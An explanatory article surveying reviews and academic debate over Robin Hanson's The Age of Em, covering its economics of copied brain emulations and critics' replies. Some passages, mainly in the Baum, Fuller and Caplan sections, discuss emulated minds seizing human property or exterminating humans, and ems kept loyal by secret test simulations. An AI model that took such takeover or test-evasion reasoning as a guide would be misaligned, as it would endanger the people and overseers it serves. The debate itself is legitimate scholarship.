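# How Robin Hanson's The Age of Em was reviewed and debated

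## What does The Age of Em predict, and who reviewed it?

*The Age of Em* is a non-fiction book about the future by the economist Robin Hanson. Oxford University Press published it in June 2016 with the subtitle *Work, Love and Life When Robots Rule the Earth*. Hanson supposes that engineers will one day run copies of human brains as software, and he tries to work out what sort of society those copies would form, including where they would live, what they would earn, whom they would marry and how they would swear.

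Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Many of his readers know him from his blog, Overcoming Bias, which has had eight million visits according to his university biography page, *Robin D. Hanson*. He has also spent decades promoting prediction markets, in which people bet on an event and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In the book, the new society might use these markets to govern itself.

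### From one scanned brain to a new economy

"Em" is Hanson's word for a brain emulation, a computer model of one particular person's brain. The book's *Introduction* (2016) and opening chapters describe how technicians would make one. They would scan the person's brain finely enough to record the features of its cells and the connections between them, then build a computer model that processes signals according to those features and connections. A good enough model would respond to a given input much as the original brain would, so one could talk to it and persuade it to do a job. Other writers call the idea whole brain emulation or mind uploading, and it was common in science fiction long before Hanson took it up.

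Hanson often explains brain emulation by comparing it to moving old software to a new kind of computer. A firm can study the program and rewrite it, or it can write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and move the program across without understanding it. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists what emulating a brain would require: cheap, fast, parallel computers, scans with fine spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its state and sends signals out. None of these is ready, but he thinks all of them plausibly could be within about a century.

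The book also depends on ems arriving before other kinds of human-level AI. Hanson, a former AI researcher, had asked people with at least twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in the last twenty. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. So he assumes that ems come first, and that ordinary AI software is less than halfway to human ability when they do.

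An em is a computer file, so whoever holds the file can copy it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives an example on his blog, Slate Star Codex. To fill a thousand programming jobs today, Google must find a thousand people, but in the em economy it would find one very clever, very hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times.

Her pay falls because her talent, though undiminished, is no longer scarce once she can be copied. In an invented example, an hour of her work is worth $100 to Google, and the hardware she runs on rents for $5 an hour. If only one of her existed, she could ask for nearly $100. But a second copy is just as good and can cover its rent at any wage above $5. The copies, along with rivals scanned from other able people, therefore underbid one another until the wage nears $5, below which none of them can pay for their hardware. Because programmers are now so cheap,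 employers also create more posts, until the last hour of programming they buy is worth only about $5 to them.

In this setting, a "subsistence wage" is pay that just covers the rent of an em's hardware. Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted the passage in a post on Econlib on the day of publication. It includes two conditions, that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. There must also be enough rival "clans" (a clan is all the copies of one original person), since a single clan could demand higher pay. In the chapter summaries on the book's website, *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson writes that with a thousand scanned humans competing for jobs, and a thousand useful tweaks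 to their minds available, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities.

The passage Caplan quotes includes an odd corollary. If employers today hire few lawyers relative to janitors because lawyers cost more, em employers will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, because the two will cost about the same.

Poor ems don't suffer hunger, cold or illness. Most ems live and work in virtual reality, where a beautiful body and a sunlit view cost almost nothing. But the computers, energy, cooling and real estate they need cost money, so most ems work hard for at least half of their waking hours.

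Hanson argues that copying would also speed up economic growth. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them, and the human population grows slowly. This is why, in his view, the world economy takes about fifteen years to double its output. If factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth.

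Hanson estimates the new doubling time in two ways. The first is based on manufacturing. A machine shop or factory today needs roughly one to three months to make machines similar in quantity and value to those it contains. The second is based on past growth. Forager populations doubled about every 250,000 years, farming populations about every 1,000, and the industrial economy about every 15. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 at the first transition and about 67 at the second, and dividing 15 years by those factors gives between three weeks and three months. Hanson's working figure is about a month. The two estimates agree well, but the historical one rests on only two transitions, and Hanson concedes that his regularities come from "only a few data points".

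### The features that drew argument

Hanson uses the same historical pattern to estimate how long the em era would last. By his count, the economy doubled about seven to ten times in each past era. If it doubled every month, a similar era would end in a year or two of calendar time. Something stranger may follow, but he does not try to predict what.

The typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a year or two is a very long time to ems. An em experiences about eighty years in a calendar month, and sees its economy double about once per human lifetime of subjective time. By its own clock, its economy grows more slowly than ours. Em speeds range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, and the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. A robot body that felt natural to a typical em would be two millimetres tall.

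Even poor ems can retire, because an em costs less to run at a slower speed. In Alexander's example, full speed costs $100 a year and an em has saved $10. At a thousandth of full speed, its hardware costs ten cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1 per cent interest. The em can then run indefinitely, provided nothing happens to the data centre, while experiencing about one week for every twenty years that pass outside.

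Most ems at any given moment are what Hanson calls spurs, copies that split off to do a task of a few hours and then end or retire to a far slower speed. In his talk, he describes an em plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. Each day, once the plumber was rested and ready, a thousand copies split off, each did a two-hour job, and one of them carried on to the next day. Counting all the copies, the plumber worked more than 99 per cent of the time. Hanson compares a spur's ending to a party at which you have taken a drug that will wipe your memory of the evening. You could think that you are about to die, or that you will simply not remember the party tomorrow. He predicts that ems will take the second attitude because a competitive economy selects for minds that get along with it, but he does not claim that the attitude is philosophically correct.

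Humans who never became ems play a marginal role. They can no longer earn wages, and Hanson told Paula Klein of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that all of them must retire quickly. But they start out owning the capital, and if the economy doubles every month, their investments grow so fast that collectively they become rich. In the talk, however, he says that people who own little besides their ability to work will starve unless they have already acquired insurance or a share in someone else's wealth. To explain why ems would let idle humans keep their property, he notes that workers today do not rob retirees, partly because both groups rely on the same institutions.

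### Method and stated confidence

Hanson says he is trying not to be creative. He assumes one new technology, then asks what the standard results in each discipline imply for a world with cheap ems, starting with physics and electrical engineering, moving on to economics and business, and ending with sociology and psychology. Alexander quotes a small example about work breaks. Studies suggest that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores about 1 per cent a minute, so roughly a tenth of the working day should go to breaks, with no more than an hour or two between them. Hanson concludes that employers will design many em tasks to take about an hour, and that many spurs will last about that long.

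Hanson calls the result a baseline scenario, meaning what would probably happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. He simplifies freely, assuming that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, that the transition is over, and that ems have grown used to their world. He also treats the emulations as black boxes. Their owners can copy, pause, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but do not understand it well enough to splice one person's memories into another. He says in the talk that economists look for their keys under the lamppost, and when a question got hard he went on to the next. He mostly leaves aside whether the em world would be good, though he writes that "to most ems, it seems good to be an em."

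In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent without that condition. If the figures are exact and the analysis is useless whenever the assumptions fail, they imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions come true. "Usefully inform" is a modest standard. Andy Fitch, interviewing him in December 2017 for the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, noted that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Hanson already expects to get some details wrong, so criticism of his premise or method is more serious than criticism of a single detail.

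### The coverage, 2016 to 2018

Years before publication, Hanson posted a call for criticism of a 62,000-word draft, and 137 people sent comments. Eighteen months later, in *Oxford To Publish The Age Of Em*, he announced that the manuscript had reached 212,000 words and had a publisher. The blogger Jake Seliger briefly noted the announcement in *Robin Hanson's "The Age of Em" scheduled for 2016*, dated 31 March 2015. An early web page for the book, Hanson's *The Age of Em*, gave a publication date of March 2016, but the hardback came out on 1 June at $34.95, according to the NetGalley listing for *The Age of Em* (2016), where reviewers could get advance copies.

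The fullest record of the coverage is George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list that Hanson compiled himself. It has half a dozen items on the book for January 2016, including pieces in the online magazines OZY and Splice Today, one at Tech Insider, and a post by the economist Tyler Cowen on his blog Marginal Revolution. It then has almost nothing until the second half of May. There are more than thirty items for June and about half as many for July. Coverage continues steadily through the autumn, including a profile in *The Chronicle Review* in October.

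Well over a third of the June items on the press list are podcasts, broadcasts or interviews with Hanson rather than reviews, including one on Oxford's own podcast. Others mention the book in pieces about something else, such as a *New Yorker* article on the odds that we live in a computer simulation. The list is also incomplete, since it lacks the *Financial Times* review, which Hanson discussed on his blog. His second list, *Media about The Age of Em*, on the book's website, is mostly undated but shows how widely interest spread, from BBC Radio Wales to *Entertainment Weekly* and a Lithuanian science column.

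For the reviews proper, Hanson kept a running tally on Overcoming Bias. In late May, in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews*, he had the *Financial Times* and four reviews on the web. By early June, in *Age of Em Criticism*, he had ten and a half, and he sorted them by where they had appeared:

| Hanson's category | Reviews counted | Where, or by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream media | 3 | *Financial Times*, *The Guardian*, *Reason* |
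| Widely read blogs | 2.5 | Tyler Cowen, Scott Alexander, and the first half of a two-part review by Bryan Caplan |
| Other blogs | 5 | Anders Sandberg, Neerav Kingsland, Peter McCluskey, Peter St Onge, Richard Jones |

Hanson said he wanted to collect criticism, especially from experts writing about their own subjects. He left out three Goodreads reviews and one Amazon review because they mentioned no expertise and offered no criticism specific to a field. He also answered several of the critics in the same post. The post is useful for finding reviews, but it doesn't replace reading them, because Hanson chose every excerpt. It also appeared before the *Guardian* published Steven Poole's review of the book on 15 June, so its *Guardian* entry is a column by Zoe Williams on work and robots.

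Scholarly and specialist responses came later. Hanson's press list dates Seth Baum's review for the journal *Futures* to March 2017, and that July the magazine *Cryonics* gave much of an issue to the book. The issue's contributors included the novelist David Brin, who had already endorsed the book on its jacket. *Nature* included the book in a column on new paperbacks in April 2018.

The revised paperback followed on 5 June 2018, with 18 per cent more text and 42 per cent more citations. In *Age of Em Paperback*, Hanson wrote that he had given over 100 talks on the book. He acknowledged that many readers were disappointed that he would not say whether he loved or hated the em world. He still declined to, because critics could then accuse him of bending the analysis to fit his values. He added that his audiences had always raised the question of values themselves.

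## How did newspapers and magazines judge the book?

The two fullest newspaper reviews came out in June 2016, and both reviewers found the em world grim. Steven Poole, in the *Guardian*, called that world "quite horrific for everyone involved" and doubted nearly everything else about the book. Daniel Levitin, a neuroscientist writing in the *Wall Street Journal*, coined the word "dyspeptic-topia" for it, but he praised the book warmly and said he hoped the ems would come soon.

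Hanson, in *Wall Street Journal on Age of Em*, quoted Levitin's praise at length. Levitin called the book "not put-downable" and said Hanson had anticipated all his objections, including the admittedly unscientific one that it all sounds creepy. He also valued what the book teaches about the present, recommending it as an overview of the social psychology of productivity and pointing the *Journal*'s readers to its material on negotiation, price-setting and fees.

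Levitin doubted that engineers were as close to emulating human brains as the forecast needs them to be. If they were, he would expect somebody to have already emulated an ant's brain, a Venus flytrap or even tree bark. Hanson doesn't answer this in his post. He could have said that he allows about a century for the technology, so the lack of an emulated ant in 2016 doesn't refute him. But his own account of emulation makes the doubt harder to dismiss. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview on *Scientific American*'s blog network, John Horgan asked him how engineers could emulate brains that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that a signal-processing model of each type of cell would be enough. If so, emulating an ant's brain takes the same kind of knowledge as emulating a human one and far less scanning, so insects should come first. The lack of emulated insects was therefore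 some evidence that the work was still at an early stage.

### Poole's objections and Hanson's replies

In *Guardian on Age of Em*, Hanson answered Poole's review point by point. Poole, noting Hanson's remark that the book reads more like an encyclopedia, had asked what its sources were. Hanson replied that the references take up 31 pages and that other readers had complained of too many. That answers a question about citations, but Poole may have meant the harder objection that nobody can have a source for facts about a society that doesn't exist.

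Poole went on to argue that we cannot study the future, because it either doesn't exist or is out of reach. Hanson replied that people build theories from data on the past and present so that they can say something where they have no data. This is a good answer to Poole, whose claim as worded would also rule out predicting an eclipse. But it doesn't show that Hanson's theories apply to emulated minds, because economists and psychologists tested those theories on people, who could not be copied, paused or run at a thousand times normal speed.

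Poole also thought readers should be wary of Hanson's casual reliance on common sense, especially since many of the book's judgments are rather unusual. Hanson objected that Poole implied there were mistakes without naming any. His objection is fair for the passage he quotes, but it doesn't defend common sense as a method.

Poole seems to have misread the book on two other points. He found its tone misanthropic because Hanson describes people today as maladapted to their environment. Hanson means this in the evolutionary sense, which doesn't imply disliking people. David Lorimer (2016), in *books in brief*, a short notice in the magazine *Network Review*, gives the example that people in richer cultures don't have enough children. Poole also complained of an "unargued assumption" that society would return to pre-industrial norms, but Hanson does argue for this, and the chapter summaries on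 his website outline his reasoning. He argues that it took strong cultural pressure to turn foragers into farmers, and that people feel this pressure less as they grow rich, so their values have been drifting back towards those of foragers. Ems are poor again, so the pressure returns and they become more like farmers. In his reply to Poole, Hanson added that he expects attitudes to change in this way, but institutions only where attitudes drive them, as may be true of democracy.

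Poole's objection about death was stronger. He wrote that if someone proposed to upload his mind into a robot and then destroy his body, he would take it as a threat of murder. The first ems will have human minds, so they may well react in the same way, in which case many of the stranger social developments Hanson predicts won't happen. Hanson agreed that the first scans would destroy the brain, but he said that only a few people out of billions need to be willing, and that if there were only a few, each would earn trillions.

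Hanson's reply works for scanning, because his economy needs only about a thousand originals, or roughly one in seven million of the people alive in 2016. He could have made it stronger by adding that ems would inherit the minds of people who volunteered, so Poole's own horror is little evidence of how they would feel. The trillions are less persuasive because they depend on scarcity, and the low wages Hanson forecasts arrive only when enough rivals have joined to end it.

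But the em economy also needs ems who accept deletion, and people willing to be scanned may not accept it. A volunteer may agree to a destructive scan because she expects to wake up afterwards, whereas a spur, or short-lived copy, must accept that it will be deleted within hours while another copy carries on.

Ronald Bailey's review in Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, is mostly a careful summary. But after quoting Hanson's claim that deleting a copy made a few hours ago is a rather small loss, Bailey asked, "Really?" He wrote that each of these short-lived copies, called spurs, would be fully aware and have its own identity, so he saw "a huge potential source of conflict". He also suggested that a revolt might fail because a spur would get only the energy and computing time its task required, leaving it little opportunity to plot.

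The book contains another possible check on rebellion. According to Hanson's summaries, ems agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, so an em in an unusual situation suspects a test and behaves loyally. Like Bailey's suggestion, this explains why an unwilling spur might obey, but not why a spur would be willing. For that, Hanson relies on competition to favour minds that take deletion calmly. Neither the scarcity of volunteers nor their pay is relevant to whether such minds exist.

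Hanson overlooked this doubt in his June tally of reviews, where he wrote that Bailey summarised the book without evaluating it, except to note that other futurists foresee other paths.

Poole's last two complaints were smaller. He found it underwhelming that ems would "probably" build true artificial intelligence within about a year. Hanson said he had offered this only as one possibility, and Bailey had also taken it as something that could plausibly happen. Poole also wondered why Hanson, who has arranged for cryonic preservation after his death, would want to wake up in such a gloomy future. Hanson answered that he doesn't find the em world appalling, and would be quite disappointed if he saw it up close and changed his mind. He also complained that dislike of the em world seemed to turn into dislike of his analysis. That may be true of Poole, but Levitin admired the analysis even though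 he also thought the world looked grim.

### Mate preferences, rights and the division of wealth

Sarah O'Connor reviewed the book for the *Financial Times*. She thought it succeeded on its own terms, but noted that Hanson was briefest and most tentative on some of the most profound questions because he had chosen to concentrate on what he could predict. She wrote that this left a hole that science fiction writers might have to fill. In *FT Reviews Age of Em*, Hanson was pleased that she understood his aim.

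Hanson's treatment of em rights shows this brevity. In his summaries, he allows for many possible laws on who may create an em. He says that em slavery is possible, but that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, and he doesn't discuss it further. That may be enough for a forecast of wages and output, which slavery would then change little, but it doesn't help readers who want to know what people would owe to an em.

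O'Connor also warned that the book requires readers to believe today's economic and social theories will hold in a very strange world. She found some forecasts old-fashioned, such as the prediction that male ems will prefer youthful good looks in a partner while female ems will prefer wealth and status. Hanson cited research that found these differences across many cultures. He said that, if anything, they seem stronger in countries with more equality between the sexes.

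Given Hanson's premise, this is a good answer, because ems would inherit human tastes. He told Horgan that they would keep even the desires that no longer serve a purpose. It is less clear how ems would apply those tastes when choosing a partner. In Hanson's virtual reality all ems can look spectacular, and those who earn wages earn about the same, so looks and pay would distinguish suitors much less than they do now.

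Some readers doubted that ems would ever arrive. Hanson replied that if the future deserves a hundred books on different scenarios, a scenario with a 1 per cent chance deserves one of them. He repeated the argument when Horgan asked whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment. This is a reasonable case for writing the book, but a 1 per cent chance wouldn't support Hanson's stronger claim in it that his analysis will usefully inform at least a tenth of future situations.

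Zoe Williams used the book in her *Guardian* column to ask how we would distribute resources in a world without work, as Hanson reported. She was less interested in whether he was right. The em world has more work than ours, and Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of income than they do today, but ems would earn those wages. The question still applies to humans, and Hanson's answer is that they would live on what they already own, which offers little to people who own nothing.

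### Forecast or science fiction?

Horgan introduced his interview by saying that the book was getting admiring reviews even from people who found its predictions improbable. One of his two examples was the *Guardian*, which had compared Hanson's vision to the work of Hieronymus Bosch, a painter famous for his scenes of hell. The word "admiring" overstates that review's praise, given what Poole thought of the em world.

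David Wescott (2016) profiled Hanson in *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?*, published in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in October. Wescott watched him lecture to baffled undergraduates and then speak to about 45 people at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, where he sold one copy of the book. The profile is mainly about how universities treat speculative work. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, told Wescott that funders send broad forecasts to specialists, who each find the study interesting but want more done in their own niche. He said any such forecast looks shallow to a specialist.

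This argument has some merit, though it would excuse a bad forecast as readily as a good one. Hanson's colleague John Nye was blunter. Over lunch with Wescott and several George Mason economists, he said that Hanson is so fond of generalisations that he often ignores varying details, which leads him to both good ideas and crazy ones. Hanson said the habit came from physics.

Brian Clegg, who gave the book three stars on a popular science review blog, criticized the method more precisely. Hanson defends forecasting by pointing to past forecasts that came true, which Clegg called cherry-picking. He argued that some of the many thousands of guesses about the future are bound to be right, and that much of the accuracy in Hanson's examples appears only with hindsight. Hanson's reply to Poole doesn't answer this objection. Theory may be the only way to study the future, but finding out how well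 it works requires counting the failures along with the successes. Clegg also expected brain scanning to take rather longer than a century.

He suggested reading the book as a "theory of science fiction" and thought any novelist in the genre should rush out and buy it. Tony Lee took a similar view in *Book Reviews* (Lee, 2017), in the British science fiction magazine *Interzone*. He thought Hanson tried in vain to deny the book's science-fictional content, and called him "a somewhat unreliable narrator". Yet Lee named the book among his six best non-fiction books of the year and called it an invaluable guide for people interested in "quasi-utopian states", whereas Poole had found its world hellish.

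### Gripping or dry?

The reviewers disagreed as sharply about the writing. Levitin couldn't put the book down and called Hanson an amiable narrator. Poole found it "much drier than fiction". Clegg thought the idea was brilliant but the book was "a pain" to read, because it was a series of statements with no narrative flow and references interrupted the sentences. He compared it to Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, as a book that ought to delight anyone interested in its subject but doesn't. Bryan Caplan, on Econlib, found it hard to follow for anyone who didn't already know Hanson's thought well.

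Some readers had both reactions. In Science Friday's *The Best Science Books Of 2016* (2016), a radio round-up, the *Scientific American* editor Lee Billings picked the book as one of the year's best. He called it "very fun but very tough to get through", and said all the detail made it difficult. He also praised its rigour in following the idea through to love, death and architecture.

In September 2016, the novelist Ian McEwan told *Entertainment Weekly* that he was reading *The Age of Em* and a history by David Fromkin, but he gave no opinion of either. A university blog post, *McEwan says Rabbit books best contender for Great American Novel* (2016), reproduces his answers to the magazine's questionnaire. They are weak evidence that he admired the book, though he is sometimes counted among its admirers.

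The chapter summaries on Hanson's website give an idea of the style that divided these readers. He states separate conclusions one after another, all in the same tone. He writes that pipes fill about half the volume of an em city and may carry ice slurry in and nearly boiling water out, that successful ems tend to be married, religious and early risers, and that ems usually have a right to suicide. Scott Alexander, who really liked the book, remarked on its professorial monotone in his Slate Star Codex *Book Review* (2016).

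The book gives readers who enjoy working out consequences a new one every few lines, and they can stop to argue with any of them. Levitin and Billings seem to have read it that way, and Lorimer thought the sheer amount of detail let readers engage with the scenario and reflect on their own lives. For readers who want a story or a single developing argument, each conclusion is just another item in a list, because there are no characters to follow and little depends on what came before. Clegg judged the book as popular science, where he could reasonably expect some narrative, though he doubted that Hanson had meant it as that.

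Hanson's even tone may also have contributed to Poole's moral distaste. He describes the deletion of a person in the same tone as plumbing and never shows alarm. Wescott, who thought the book read like "a bizarre history textbook", reported that Hanson had considered writing fiction set in the em world and had a drawerful of ideas for it.

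## What did academic critics object to?

Two scholars reviewed *The Age of Em* in academic journals: Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in *Futures*, and the sociologist Steve Fuller in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*. The other academics discussed here, an economist, a physicist and two political scientists, published on blogs, where Hanson often answered within days. General searches turn up no review in an economics journal, so the closest scrutiny of the book's economics came from blog posts by Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan.

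### Baum and Fuller on what happens to humans

In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Baum (2017) welcomed a social scientist's take on a subject that physical scientists, computer scientists and philosophers usually write about. He called the book by far the most detailed description of an em world and suggested using it as an encyclopedia. He found it harder to read straight through, partly because Hanson's explanation of how the em world begins is split between parts of chapters 12 and 28.

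Some of Hanson's evidence seemed strained to Baum. To support the claim that ems would still gain from crowding into cities, Hanson had cited an article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum agreed that em cities might be large for similar reasons, but said that this doesn't follow from the size of data centres. In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replied with standard urban economics. He argued that travel congestion is one of the main things that limit cities, that ems would suffer much less of it, and that most of the forces that draw businesses together would remain. This argument is far better than the citation, so Baum seems to have identified a weak reference for a fairly strong conclusion.

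He also thought the book reflected Hanson's own tastes. He learned little about ems from the pages on prediction markets and combinatorial auctions (auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods), which seemed meant to promote both schemes for use today. He wrote that other authors would often reach different conclusions about the same topics. Hanson replied that futurists routinely imagine better machines but never better institutions, and that a competitive world should adopt both. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why ems should settle on the particular institutions Hanson favours.

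Their larger disagreement was over whether humans would keep their wealth. Baum expected ems that were much smarter than people and eager for profit to take it by trickery or threats. Hanson pointed out that clever people have always lived among less clever ones, who have usually kept their property. But this history is only limited reassurance, because clever people don't think a thousand times faster than their neighbours, as ems would.

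Baum called the book "pro-em" and quoted a passage in which Hanson proposes subsidies to bring the em era sooner and make the transition smoother. Baum thought this position could be quite dangerous. Hanson repeated that he had tried to stay neutral, but his reply doesn't mention the subsidy proposal, which is hard to read as neutral.

Baum had already argued for caution in October 2016, in *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, on Scientific American's blog network. He warned that if uploads are not conscious, which science can't yet rule out, replacing humans with them would remove what makes life worth living. A few bombs could also destroy a population packed into a few giant cities. He saw a case for delaying research that leads towards uploading, but thought the medical and other benefits of neuroscience and brain imaging probably outweigh the risk for now.

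Fuller admired Hanson more, and credited him with the most substantive contributions of any economist to defining transhumanism today, meaning the movement to take people beyond their biological limits. But in extracts that Hanson published with Fuller's permission, he also worried that ems might come to treat humans as humans treat other primates. As he read the book, kindly ems would keep people in something like the sanctuaries we provide for protected species, which he called "trans-species paternalism". People might live there without much pain, but lose the chance for the kind of self-transformation that had produced ems. He suggested that Hanson consider a "zoopolis", in which the law gives other species a formal place in political and economic life.

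Hanson again compared humans to retirees. He said nobody would forbid them to do anything, though limited means would encourage them to live away from the em cities. The comparison fits the start of the em era, when humans own nearly everything. It fits less well later, because Hanson expects their share of wealth to become small, and Fuller's sanctuary then looks more plausible.

Fuller also doubted that anyone could supply enough energy to run so many computers. Hanson answered that an em running at human speed would use much less energy than a human brain. But the typical em would run far faster, and there would be a great many of them, so the comparison doesn't settle how much energy they would need in total.

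### Caplan on docile workers and monthly growth

Caplan first praised the book in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It. He credited Hanson with a new genre, "hard social science fiction", which keeps to known social science as hard science fiction keeps to known physics. He thought Malthus's model had failed for centuries to describe human beings, but would finally apply once minds could be copied. Within a week he had published ten criticisms on Econlib.

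The first objection was that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. He says he is setting aside whether ems are conscious, but he writes about them as our descendants and leaves biological humans almost entirely out. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, also on Bet On It, Caplan estimated that humans get about 2 per cent of the book and said a truly agnostic author would have given them about half. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that avoiding words like "people" would have made the book unreadable, and that so little happens to humans in the em era that giving them equal space would have made it very short.

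Caplan, in his reply to Hanson, found the book's focus on ems bizarre, since humans in the scenario become fabulously rich and idle almost overnight. He asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their religion and politics. These are good questions, and social scientists know more about rich humans than about ems. His demand that half the book be about humans is harder to defend, because an author can be unsure whether ems are conscious and still write mostly about them on the grounds that they do nearly all the work.

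Caplan's objection about docility could undermine more of the book. Hanson often infers how ems will behave from how humans behave, since ems are copies of humans. But employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, and Caplan expected them to pick the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If he is right, there is little point in discussing ems' love lives or religion.

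Hanson replied that workers have varied widely in the past while remaining recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and employees in rich countries now tolerate more explicit ranking than most foragers or farmers would have. Ems might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but he thought comparisons with humans would still be useful. He also said that the few hundred most productive people alive are the best guide to ems, and that these people are not docile.

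Caplan also asked why owners wouldn't enslave ems and motivate them with pain. Hanson argues from research on motivation that threats are useful only for the most routine physical work. Caplan objected that this research concerns workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of execution. He added that owners would know very accurately what each em could do, so they could set demanding targets without punishing ems for missing impossible ones.

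One bomb project shows that frightened people can do creative work, but not that they do it better than well-treated people, which is what an owner would want to know. Caplan's doubt about the research is sound, however, and it also applies to Hanson's few hundred stars, because they can leave too. Caplan's two predictions don't fit together well, since a docile em wouldn't need to be frightened. He makes nearly the same point in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, where he says docile slaves are more profitable because owners needn't spend resources on scaring them.

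In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argued that because the first scans would be destructive, the first people scanned would have to either expect decent treatment as ems or be killed against their will. That would make an em slave society harder to start, but whoever later held a volunteer's scan could ignore those expectations.

Caplan called Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month the book's "single craziest claim". One of Hanson's arguments for the forecast starts from a 3D printer that makes about half of its own parts in three days. Caplan answered that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources, and that slow humans would have to do any crucial tasks that ems did badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate.

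Hanson said one could have made the same case against farming or industry, yet growth sped up enormously both times. In his view, obstacles delay the start of a new era, and his book describes what happens once people have overcome them. Caplan replied that for the economy to double every month, people would have to overcome an accelerating series of obstacles. He could accept a 1 per cent chance of ems within a century, but he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that ems, if they came, would bring such growth. He predicted that at least 95 per cent of empirical growth economists would agree with him, though he offered no survey.

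One in a million seems far too low for something with two partial precedents. Still, the arithmetic supports his worry. Twelve monthly doublings multiply output about 4,000 times, and twenty-four multiply it nearly 17 million times. A reader commenting on Hanson's reply calculated that an economy growing at this rate could surround the sun with solar cells in about two years. The reader meant this as a friendly extension of the book, but it also suggests that growth might soon run into physical limits. Ems could double the economy every month for a while without being able to sustain that rate for the whole era.

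Caplan also thought humans would be in great danger if ems were as human as Hanson supposes. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, he put the risk at around 40 per cent in one calendar year, because ems would live through millennia in that time. His figure requires about a hundred generations. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so a year would contain about forty generations of twenty-five years each. The risk would then be 18 per cent, which is still alarming.

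Hanson answered that he had offered humans a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that in their October 2016 debate at the Soho Forum, Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation at 30 per cent. Hanson replied in a comment on the post that he had meant at most 30 per cent. Caplan hoped the em era would come, because he expected real ems to be too docile to hurt anyone.

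### The five-page test

In June, Hanson had asked Caplan to rate the book against what tenured social science professors would have produced if given the same task, judging accuracy by simple, standard academic theories. On Econlib (2016), Caplan put Hanson at about the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for the number of forecasts. He also objected to judging accuracy by standard theories, because he said everything depends on whose brains get copied and no standard theory covers that. He argued that if employers copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

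Hanson didn't think docility mattered much to most of the book, and challenged Caplan on Twitter to check five random pages. Caplan limited himself to three of the book's six parts, those on economics, organisation and sociology. He picked five pages with a random number generator (189, 216, 241, 304 and 336) and published his verdicts in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It.

Caplan agreed that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems, but doubted that ems would form clans, since he thought they would belong to their owners' teams. Hanson suggests that ems, who never fall physically ill, might use temporary mental illness as an excuse to avoid social duties. Caplan said that robot-like ems wouldn't want excuses. He wasn't sure how to score the exercise, but he lowered his estimate from 90 per cent wrong to 80.

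In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted about 35 claims in the five pages, of which Caplan had quoted 23. He set four aside, two because he thought Caplan had misread them, one because Caplan couldn't judge it and one because the dispute was over a word. By his count, Caplan disagreed with 12 of the remaining 19, or 63 per cent. Six of those disagreements came from the idea that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure fell to 31 per cent.

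Hanson's count overstates how much Caplan agreed with him. Caplan marked three of the seven claims he accepted as "very vague, but ok", and a forecast too vague to dispute is hardly a success. Without those three, Caplan disagreed with 12 of 16 claims, or 75 per cent, which is close to his own figure. He also accepted that an em economy would grow "much faster" only because he took this to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

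Five pages are too few to settle the matter. Even if the 19 claims were independent, 12 disagreements would fit a true rate anywhere from roughly 40 to 80 per cent, and the range is probably wider because claims on the same page usually share assumptions. The test measured how often two economists disagree. It couldn't measure accuracy, because there are no ems to check against. Half of the disagreements came from a single premise about docility, so docility matters more than Hanson had supposed.

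### Can engineers copy an evolved brain?

The physicist Richard Jones doubted that there would be any ems. He had given his reasons before the book appeared, in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He expected scientists to map all the connections in a human brain within decades, but only in a dead brain cut into thin sections. Such a map would leave out the brain's electrical state and what its molecules were doing. A simulation would also need the right settings for each synapse, the junction between two neurons, and those settings change as the brain learns.

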